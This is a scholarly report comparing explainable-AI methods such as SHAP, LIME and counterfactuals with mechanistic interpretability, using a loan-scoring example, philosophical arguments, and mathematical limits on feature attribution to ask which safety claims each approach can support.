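# Explaining single outputs and reverse engineering whole models: whether the two research aims differ, and which safety claims each can support

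## Background: explaining one output and explaining the whole model

Interpretability is the study of what trained AI models have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. Two research traditions study these questions. Explainable AI (XAI) explains AI decisions to the people who use a model, the people its decisions affect, its developers and its regulators. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internal parts, usually by intervening on them, to work out how the network computes its outputs. Much XAI work explains one output at a time, such as a rejected application or a flagged X-ray. Mechanistic researchers more often want to explain the whole model, many of them in order to judge whether it is safe.

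### What a trained network is

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, sums the products, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A basic layer therefore turns a list of numbers h into σ(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants and σ is the non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The last layer's activations give the output, which may be a score, a label or the next word of a text.

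Programmers write the code that sets the number and shape of a network's layers, and the procedure that trains it. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones, so nobody writes the weights directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A network that scores borrowers and one that detects tumours could have almost identical code.

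Publishing a model's weights does not make the model understandable to people. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion operations on a single picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*. A printout of all of these would be a complete explanation in their sense, since anyone who followed it could predict every output, but no person could understand it. They call a description interpretable if it is simple enough for a human to understand, and argue that it is hard for an explanation to be both complete and interpretable.

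Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, a machine-readable file without the programmer's original text. In this comparison, the network's architecture is the processor that runs the program, and the activations are its working memory. Someone reverse engineering ordinary software has to work out which part of memory holds which variable, without the programmer's names for them. Networks pose a further difficulty because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons that each correspond to a single concept, and call such a pattern a feature. In XAI, however,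 a "feature" is usually a part of the input, such as an applicant's income, so this report calls the pattern inside the network an "internal feature".

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a network to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and refuses any that score below 50. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, carries some debt and has held the same job for five years. Her application scores 40.

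A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a single output. If the average application scores 60, the attribution might divide the 20-point shortfall into −16 for income, −9 for debts and +5 for time in the job. SHAP, a widely used method built on a formula from game theory, produces contributions that add up in this way. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results near the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. For image models, the usual counterpart is a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

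A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all others unchanged. Ideally the change is as small as possible. If f is the model, x is the application and d is a measure of distance between applications, the closest counterfactual for our applicant is the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′) while f(x′) is at least 50. Wachter and colleagues do not settle which d to use. They add that several different counterfactuals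 may help more than the single nearest one, because people can change some facts about themselves more easily than others; for example, paying off a few thousand pounds of debt might also have secured the loan.

These two explanations leave out different things. The applicant can't tell from the −16 for income what salary to aim for, or from the £45,000 figure that her debts also counted against her. The bank could produce both explanations by running the model repeatedly, without looking inside it.

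A circuit-level account explains one behaviour of a model by identifying a circuit, the set of connected internal components said to carry it out. In the bank's network, for example, some neurons in an early layer might combine debts and income into something like a debt-to-income ratio. A component in a middle layer might then compare that ratio with the size of the loan, and a later one might lower the score when the result passes a threshold. Researchers can test this account with activation patching. They record the activations of the supposed ratio neurons for an applicant with few debts, write them into the refused applicant's run, and see whether her score rises. If her score does not change, that casts doubt on the account.

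The loan circuit is invented, but researchers have found similar intermediate quantities in real models for tabular data. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, studied TabPFN, a network that takes a table of solved examples and a new case to predict. They gave it data that followed the rule z = a·b + c and used a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. The probe recovered the product a·b from the middle layers, and the signal faded in later layers as the network formed the final answer. This shows that the activations carry the product, but researchers would have to change the product in the activations and observe the output to show that the network uses it.

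Describing the mechanism can also distinguish models that look alike from the outside. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN's final step as a weighted vote over the labels of the examples in its table. A similar model, TabICL, picks the class whose prototype, a kind of internal average, is nearest to the new case. TabPFN would refuse our applicant because the past borrowers it weighted most heavily had defaulted, while TabICL would refuse her because its internal representation of her was closer to that of a typical defaulter. Both could yield the same attribution and the same £45,000 figure.

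### Three distinctions that often run together

Explanations of a model differ in three separate ways: whether they cover one input or all of them, whether they describe outside behaviour or internal workings, and whether a lay person or an investigator receives them. The first two distinctions alone give four kinds of statement about the bank's model. Some of these are left out if one tradition is described as giving lay people an outside view of single decisions and the other as giving experts an inside view of everything.

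| | Outside behaviour | Internal workings |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant | Her income lowered her score by 16 points; at £45,000 the bank would have lent. | On her application, these components computed a high debt-to-income ratio and lowered the score. |
| All applicants | Changing only the name on an application does not change the bank's decision. | For any applicant, these components compute the ratio and lower the score above a threshold. |

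A local explanation covers a model's output on one input, while a global explanation covers its behaviour across inputs. Olah's argument for global explanations starts from the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the number of values in each, so no one can examine them all. A saliency map avoids this problem by describing only the model's behaviour near one input. Mechanistic research tries to interpret the weights, which are a finite description of the network however many inputs are possible.

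Plenty of mechanistic work is nevertheless local. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents "attribution graphs" of the internal steps behind a language model's output on a single prompt. In one example, the model was given the name of a fictional National Digital Analytics Group and the first letter of its acronym, N, and had to complete the rest. The graph shows separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG". The method also yields "global weights", the connections that hold across many prompts, but these are often harder to interpret.

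Barez and colleagues treat the two kinds of circuit as separate lines of research. One looks for the components behind a capability across a whole set of queries, and the other traces a single query. One much-studied capability is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers attributed this capability in the language model GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) later traced a circuit for each prompt separately in three models, and reports that no single circuit serves the task and that the circuit's structure changes with the prompt's.

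Studying a model's outputs can give a different picture from studying its internal workings. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked language models to decide on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched in every respect relevant to credit and differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The decisions showed no racial bias. But inside the main model they studied, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. Multiplying that difference and adding it back at certain middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other. Both parts of the study are global, since they concern the whole set of applications, but only the second examines the model's internal workings.

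Who receives the explanation is a separate question. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) bases its main distinction on this, arguing that explanations judged by whether they satisfy a human observer suit policy and compliance, whereas safety requires mechanistic explanations. Our applicant needs something short that she can act on, while an investigator can spend weeks on one component. But the same method can serve different recipients. Wachter and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers built their explanation tools mainly for debugging and for other researchers and programmers. An engineer who suspects a fault in the bank's model may well look at the same attribution that the applicant receives.

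The label "post-hoc" does not divide the traditions either. In its literal sense, a post-hoc explanation is one produced for an already trained model that was not built to be readable, and most mechanistic work fits that description. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classes mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc and specific to the model under study. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) does the same, and adds that it is global and needs access to the model's internals. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes its review of neurons, attention heads and representations as analysis "in a post-hoc manner". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) also classes mechanistic tools as post-hoc,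 in contrast to models designed to be readable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead reserves "post-hoc" for methods that explain individual predictions by approximation or attribution, and treats mechanistic interpretability as a separate field. This report uses the word in its literal sense.

### The two aims in their proponents' terms

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand why the model reached it, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. Gilpin and colleagues ask more broadly for models that can summarise the reasons for their behaviour, "gain the trust of users", or give insight into the causes of their decisions. The XAI programme that DARPA, the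 US military's research agency, launched in 2016 was also concerned with the people who receive explanations. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), it covered the psychology of explanation and the design of explanation interfaces as well as explainable models.

Bereska and Gavves say that mechanistic interpretability aims "to completely specify a neural network's computation", possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, a program outline that a human can read. They say that this ambition and a strong motivation towards AI safety mainly distinguish it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to "open the black box and understand all its pieces". Barez and colleagues, however, describe some researchers in the field who want tools for monitoring and steering models now, with or without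 a full understanding, and others who are motivated by scientific curiosity. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who count mechanistic interpretability as part of XAI, distinguish explainability, which concerns why a system gave an output, from interpretability, which concerns how the system works inside.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Claims that a model is safe or unsafe vary widely in scope. The table sorts them into five kinds, using this report's own classification.

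| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-case | This output depended on these factors. | The model refused this applicant because of her income and debts. |
| Reliance | Over a stated population of inputs, the model does or does not rely on a named factor. | Across last year's applications, the model's decisions did not rely on the applicant's name. |
| Presence | The model contains a named mechanism, capability or objective. | Some component of the model infers the applicant's race from her name. |
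| Absence | The model contains no such mechanism, including where no test has looked. | Nothing in the model infers race, from names or from anything else. |
| Bound | Some measure of behaviour stays within a limit over a stated set of inputs. | For every possible application with an income between £10,000 and £200,000, changing the name moves the score by at most two points. |

The claim that the model does not rely on race differs from the claim that it contains no mechanism for inferring race, though the two are easily confused. A network might infer race but not use it on any of last year's applications, in which case the reliance claim in the table could be true and the absence claim false. Absence is also harder to establish than presence, because one well-tested component is enough to show that a mechanism is present, while a long search that finds nothing may have missed it. Barez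 and colleagues hold that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, though they grant that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. A bound need not mention mechanisms at all. The two-point limit could be established without understanding the network's internals, provided that someone can prove it for every application in the stated range.

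## Philosophical arguments on whether the aims differ

Philosophers of science have asked whether explaining why a model refused someone a loan is the same kind of work as reverse engineering a network. Some argue that safety requires knowledge that no number of single-output explanations can supply. Others hold that every explanation is for a particular audience, and that safety investigators are just another audience. Several of these philosophers accept parts of both positions.

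### From safety to the whole model

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety needs a separate kind of research. They describe current XAI as a "divide-and-conquer strategy" in which researchers develop a range of methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. They credit this strategy with some successes. LIME, for instance, has helped people judge which of two rival classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations show people how to get a different decision.

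Kästner and Crook argue that vouching for the safety of a system in high-stakes use requires knowledge that carries over to new inputs, because the system will meet inputs that nobody tried in advance and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. They argue that XAI methods do not provide this knowledge, whether researchers apply one method or many. Each method picks up one kind of information, much as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its structure, and the results of different methods often stay unconnected. They say that knowledge of a model's functional organisation does carry over, meaning knowledge of which parts do what and how they work together to produce the model's behaviour. Biologists have long worked this out for organisms by breaking a process down into sub-functions, assigning each one to a part of the system, and checking the result by experiment.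 Kästner and Crook conclude that AI researchers should study trained networks in the same way, which is what they mean by mechanistic interpretability.

Their main example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers could fool it by sticking a written label on an object. It classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone, and the same weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner. Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this behaviour from ordinary reliability testing, and that highlighting the label as important would not have explained why CLIP relied on it more than on the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in neurons that respond to both images and text. Once they knew about these neurons, the behaviour was easy to predict.

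The example supports only part of the argument. A saliency map of the apple would have been enough to raise the suspicion, and a tester could then have stuck labels on a thousand other objects and counted the errors. That would support the claim that the model relies on labels, even if the tester knew nothing about its neurons. Knowing about the neurons gives a reason to expect the same error with words and objects outside the test, though an investigator would still want to try some of them.

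Kästner and Crook want a "holistic" understanding of a model, which they distinguish from a "global" one. One global method in XAI is the partial dependence plot. For the bank's network, it would show how the average score changes as income rises. This curve summarises all applicants but doesn't describe the network's parts. A holistic explanation would capture the model's entire functional structure. Kästner and Crook allow that an ideal global method might produce one, but say that no existing method comes close.

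The research they hold up as an example also falls well short of that. Olah and his colleagues, writing in the online journal Distill, studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. They generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections leading to the curve detectors. To test whether these neurons recognised only a few particular curved objects, the team also showed them artificial curves, and found that fill and colour made no difference. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) reports that the full model has between 5 and 6 million, so the part the team checked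 by rebuilding it is roughly 1% of the whole.

Kästner and Crook describe XAI and mechanistic research as complementary. They say that mechanistic research requires more resources, which may be justified only when the stakes are high.

### Explanations for a purpose

An older line of argument within XAI starts from the person who wants the explanation. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) borrows the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, on which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain what the system does. On this view, no system is opaque in itself. Physical, mathematical and everyday explanations of the same system can all be legitimate, and which is useful depends on who needs it and why.

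Zednik describes what different people need explained about a loan-scoring system. Bank tellers need to know what to type in and what comes out. The applicant needs to know why the system rated her as it did, in terms of her income and circumstances rather than the program's variables. Software engineers need to know how the network gets from input to output, because they have to change it. "Examiners" audit systems and test them for safety or legal compliance. A safety investigator is therefore an examiner in this scheme, and reverse engineering a model would be one way of explaining it to her.

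However, Zednik thinks examiners mostly ask the same sort of question as applicants. Both want to know why the system does what it does, and they find out by "looking out" at the features of the world that the system has learned to track, such as a link between foreign birth and financial risk. This approach works for detecting discrimination in a bank's decisions, but it seems too narrow for safety. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, the decisions showed no racial bias, but the model's activations differed between the two groups of applicants. An examiner who wants to know whether a model contains something that could affect its decisions later must also ask the engineers' question.

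Other authors treat the recipient's understanding as the purpose of explanation. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that an explanation is meant to make a model or decision understandable to the people with a stake in it. Páez would therefore relax the usual requirement that explanations be true, which is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models, and accept simpler models that approximate the original. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience. It argues that XAI needs good answers because explanations are of little use if users cannot understand them.

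Langer and colleagues (2021) propose a standard that fits safety more easily. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of XAI for the construction industry, they hold that XAI succeeds when it satisfies stakeholders, who want a system to be fair or safe and also want to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation that lets an investigator judge whether a model is safe meets this standard just as well as one that lets an applicant check whether her refusal was fair.

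All this may make it too easy to say that the two traditions have one aim. If an explanation is whatever helps a person with her purposes, reverse engineering qualifies, but different purposes may still need different kinds of research. Kästner and Crook also accept Humphreys' definition of opacity, but they conclude that safety needs research of its own.

Some researchers draw a boundary by audience. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) reserves the name "XAI" for work designed around what end users can understand and what stakeholders want. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining black-box models to non-specialists from explaining them to theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability with the theorists. They say that explaining models to theorists requires something like the scientific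 method, in which researchers coordinate different experiments, test hypotheses and refine theories. But they still regard mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. This definition might show more exactly where the traditions differ if we check each criterion against a feature attribution, such as the −16 points that SHAP might assign to our applicant's income.

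A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the surrounding software system, which may add tools, instructions or other models. An attribution meets this condition if the bank computes it on the network's own score, but not if the bank applies lending rules to the score and computes the attribution on the final decision, because that explanation is system-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this restriction as a limitation of mechanistic work because people deal with whole systems. For example, a group of interacting AI agents may behave in ways that an analysis of one network would not explain.

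An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. LIME seems to fail for a similar reason, since it fits a linear formula to the model's outputs and the network need not contain any such formula. SHAP is harder to classify because the applicant's income and the outputs from which SHAP calculates its scores are real, but the −16 is an average over combinations of facts that may belong to no actual applicant. Not everyone would require explanations to be ontic. Müller et al. study black-box classifiers using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which a scientific theory has to fit what people can observe but need not be true of anything hidden. By that standard, LIME's formula could be part of a good theory of the bank's model.

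A causal-mechanistic explanation describes a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. The statement "The cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no such chain. This requirement clearly excludes feature attributions, because the attribution of −16 connects the applicant's income to her score but omits the steps in between. It also excludes counterfactual explanations, even accurate ones. It may be a causal fact about the model that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, but that fact does not describe how the model works.

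Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say what they mean by "falsifiable". In the ordinary sense, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is wrong. A correctly calculated SHAP score cannot really be wrong, since the formula defines it, but people may draw wrong conclusions from it. If they conclude that a higher income would have raised the applicant's score, the bank can test this by changing the income figure and running the model again. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that XAI methods can contribute to scientific understanding when researchers embed them in a research process and make their outputs testable. Falsifiability therefore looks more like a mark of good work in either tradition than a difference between them.

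The definition comes with a standard of success. Suppose an explanation E of a model M predicts intermediate values sᵢ at each layer i for inputs from a dataset D, and the model's actual activations are xᵢ. E is "explanatorily faithful" to M over D to the extent that the sᵢ match the xᵢ. If E and M agree only on the final outputs, E has the weaker property of behavioural faithfulness. An attribution predicts no intermediate values, so its explanatory faithfulness cannot be calculated.

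Ayonrinde and Jaburi share Kästner and Crook's worry about new inputs. They argue that a purely behavioural explanation must either leave out large parts of the input space or describe them coarsely, and that either way it is not reliable enough for high-stakes use on unfamiliar inputs. But their own standard measures how well an explanation matches the model only over D, and a model may contain components that are inactive on everything in D. An account of the bank's network could match every activation on last year's applications and still be wrong about a kind of application the bank has never received. A mechanistic explanation gives better grounds than an attribution for predicting what a model will do on new inputs, but the prediction is still an extrapolation.

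The definition also leaves open which mechanistic explanation is best. Much like Zednik, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that this depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals, since guaranteeing a model's performance takes a more precise explanation than intervening crudely does. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true division into parts. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into internal features, yield more or fewer features depending on researchers' settings. Williams and colleagues suggest that different divisions may suit different goals, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, although many researchers see the variation as a defect. Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each model has a unique ideal explanation, which can also be examined mathematically.

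### How much a safety investigator needs to understand

Kästner and Crook's argument depends on whether safety requires understanding the whole model or only the parts that matter to a given hazard. They answer the objection that large models are too complex by conceding that researchers need not explain a model "all the way down" to its parameters, and that fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough. For example, someone worried about how labels affect an airport scanner has to understand how the scanner processes text and how this affects its verdict, but can probably ignore its curve detectors.

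How much she needs to understand also depends on the claim she wants to make. For an absence claim, such as that nothing in the bank's network infers race, she has to check every part where such a component might be, but she doesn't have to understand everything those parts do. She could leave the network's treatment of debts largely unexplained, provided she can establish that it carries no information about race.

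Kästner and Crook have a stronger argument about hazards that nobody has thought of. Investigators cannot pick out the relevant parts in advance if they do not know what they are looking for, and written labels are not an obvious danger for an image classifier. However, mechanistic research has a similar difficulty. Rabiza notes that philosophers identify mechanisms by the phenomena they produce, and Williams and colleagues add that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a behaviour that needs explaining. Researchers who start from known behaviours may come across surprising components, but they are not guaranteed to find the dangerous ones. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend careful studies of behaviour in unusual cases, to find new things to explain and to suggest how the model might work inside. They call a sharp contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches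 "at best, misleading".

Understanding a whole model may also be impossible in practice. Rabiza favours the mechanistic approach but accepts that it may work only on small subsystems, because the parts of a large network can depend on one another so heavily that they are hard to separate. Kästner and Crook reply that this is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts will show how far researchers can take networks apart. Another objection is that companies build models faster than anyone can explain them. Kästner and Crook answer that findings about one model may transfer to others, and that a requirement to explain models, even if slow to meet, could give democratic politics time to react.

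These replies justify pursuing holistic understanding, but they do not show that it will be available when someone has to decide whether to deploy a system. Without it, investigators will have to choose particular hazards, study the parts of the model that bear on them, and test the rest from outside. That would be quite close to the divide-and-conquer strategy, with mechanistic methods added.

### One account for two audiences

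If researchers did find the mechanism behind a decision, they might be able to simplify it for the person affected. Rabiza proposes a similar idea, based on the fact that mechanisms are nested. Each part is made up of smaller parts, so one account can offer several levels of detail. Developers could use the lower levels to find errors, while end users could receive a simplified overview. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) similarly suggests that layered explanations might serve several groups with different motives and requirements.

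The idea works well for the invented loan circuit. Suppose our applicant owes £12,000, which is 40% of her income, and the network lowers the score of anyone whose debts exceed 27% of their income. If this is the only obstacle to her loan, the bank can work out that she needs either an income of about £45,000 or about £4,000 less debt. It can tell her this without mentioning neurons. The investigator can use the same account to predict how the network will treat other applicants, as long as the circuit works the same way for them.

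Even here, someone has to decide what to leave out, and knowing the mechanism is not enough to make that choice. Whether to tell the applicant about her salary or her debts depends on which she can more easily change, as does the choice between counterfactuals. This difficulty is fairly mild, since a bank could tell her about both, but it means that explaining a decision well requires knowing something about the recipient as well as the model.

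Larger networks raise a more serious problem. Rabiza points out that a network may use subtle or abstract patterns for which people have no concepts, and that understanding even a simplified account can take some technical skill. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that humans can understand what matters in such systems, given good enough explanations. They do not argue that it is true, but say that mechanistic interpretability will fail unless at least a weak version of it holds. Kästner and Crook are more confident, arguing that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things.

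Specialists may need simplification as well. In *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, Ratti and López Rubio discuss biologists who use machine learning to build models of biological mechanisms. They argue that the more components such a model has, the less it explains, because the biologists can no longer understand it. If the same holds for accounts of neural networks, a safety investigator will also work from a simplified version. She and the applicant would then differ mainly in which errors they can tolerate. The applicant can manage with a rough rule that holds for cases close to her own. A simplification that omits one rarely used component might be harmless to almost every applicant but invalidate the investigator's conclusion.

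### One aim at two scales, or two aims

The loan circuit is good evidence for the view that both traditions have one aim at two scales. Anyone who knows how the network treats every application can apply that knowledge to a single one, so a complete global explanation contains the local explanations. The same research could also serve both sets of concerns. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that mechanistic interpretability might reveal an AI system's goals and plans, which matter for safety, and its reasons for decisions and the biases in them, which matter for ethics. On the one-aim view, XAI researchers explain single decisions because these are easier to explain, and would welcome an explanation of the whole model.

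Attributions for thousands of applicants would not reveal a model's mechanism, since models that work as differently as TabPFN and TabICL could yield the same attributions. A mechanistic account therefore contains more information. But this does not show that the people who receive attributions have no use for the additional information. An applicant contesting a loan refusal might well want to know that the network compared her with the wrong borrowers.

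Those who see two aims can argue instead from what makes an explanation fail. An explanation that the applicant cannot understand has failed, however accurate it is, whereas an account of a circuit that only a few specialists can follow may succeed completely if it lets them judge the model correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that much of the earlier work explained a network's results for the sake of some task, such as medical diagnosis, whereas they want to explain the network itself. An explanation can fully achieve one aim without serving the other. The advice to aim for £45,000 may be all that the applicant needs, even if the network also contains a component, inactive on her application, that infers race from names. That component could matter more to the safety investigator than anything else in the model. A proof that no such component exists would reassure the investigator but would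 not tell the applicant how to get a loan.

This argument is better than the one from scale, but it distinguishes aims by people's purposes and so yields more than two. Zednik's software engineer, who has to change the network, and his examiner, who has to judge it, would also have different aims.

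## What mathematical results say each kind of explanation can establish

Mathematics offers a way to compare explanations regardless of who receives them. If two models behave differently but would receive the same explanation, nobody can tell from it which model they have. Several results of this kind limit what people can infer from attributions. Researchers have since found similar limits for circuits, and have also used knowledge of a mechanism to prove that a model behaves well.

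### What a Shapley value leaves open

SHAP takes its scores from a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model has M inputs, and let v(S) be its output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The score for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

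where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, after the inputs in S have already switched. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The score is therefore the average effect of switching input i, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch.

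*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that it is the only method that expresses an output as a sum of scores and satisfies three conditions. The scores and the baseline output must add up to the model's output. A missing input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's score must not fall.

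A score can meet all three conditions and still reveal little about other applicants. Suppose two banks use models that take two yes-or-no inputs, high income and low debts, and output 1 for a loan. One model computes AND, so it lends only to people with both, while the other computes OR and lends to people with at least one. An applicant has both, so her input is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0). Two inputs can be switched in two orders, so the score for income is ½[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(1,1) − f(0,1)].

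- For AND, this is ½[0 − 0] + ½[1 − 0] = 0.5.
- For OR, it is ½[1 − 0] + ½[1 − 1] = 0.5.

Debts also score 0.5 in both models, by symmetry. The two banks would therefore give her the same explanation, and it would be exactly right for each model. Yet the OR bank lends to an applicant at the neighbouring point (1,0), who has a high income and high debts, while the AND bank refuses him.

The calculation includes each model's output at (1,0), but the averaging cancels it out. If a model outputs c at both (1,0) and (0,1), the score is ½c + ½(1 − c), which equals 0.5 for every c. The same exact local explanation therefore fits any number of models that differ in how they treat other people.

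A different baseline can distinguish the two banks. If the comparison is with the neighbour at (1,0), low debts score 1 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model. But the analyst chooses the baseline and makes several other such choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. For Shapley scores, an analyst can define v(S) by setting the remaining inputs to fixed reference values, by averaging over a reference group, or by averaging only over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The last two definitions are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent, which income and debts rarely are. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude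 that the question of which explanation is correct usually amounts to which assumptions one prefers.

### What nobody can infer from attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler functions, the model's scores are the sums of those functions' scores. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorem also requires a sufficiently rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better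 than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

To see why, suppose a bank scores people on income alone, our applicant's £30,000 earns her 40 points, and the average score is 60. Completeness fixes the attribution at 40 − 60 = −20. A slightly higher income could raise her score in one model and lower it in another that gives richer applicants enough extra points to keep the average at 60. The attribution is −20 in both models. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, since a bank could build its score by adding up functions like these.

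Suppose she uses a rule, possibly a random one, to decide from the attribution whether a small rise in income would help. The attribution is the same number for both models, so she answers "yes" with the same probability p in each case. She is right about one model with probability p and about the other with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models that banks train. It also does not hold for simple classes of models. If the bank's model is linear, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the score is w(x − x̄), where w is the slope, x is the applicant's income and x̄ is the average income. If the applicant earns £30,000 and the average is £40,000, a score of −20 implies that each extra £1,000 adds two points. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because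 they are not complete. A gradient gives the model's slope at the applicant's exact input, but the slope may change a short distance away.

An attribution method can satisfy reasonable requirements such as completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, and still not support the inferences that people want to draw. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of such requirements at once.

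Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task and then querying the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would secure the loan, the bank can raise the figure from £30,000 to £45,000 in steps of £100 and run the model 150 times. This answers her question at those incomes without a theory of attribution. Harder questions take more queries. The method also works only for questions that someone has thought to ask, and only if a computer can sample the relevant changes well enough.

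Counterfactual explanations have a similar limit. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the space of functions the model might compute. By that definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. Stronger assumptions about the model can make them informative. Without such assumptions, the £45,000 figure can still be true and useful to our applicant, but it does not narrow down how the model treats everyone else.

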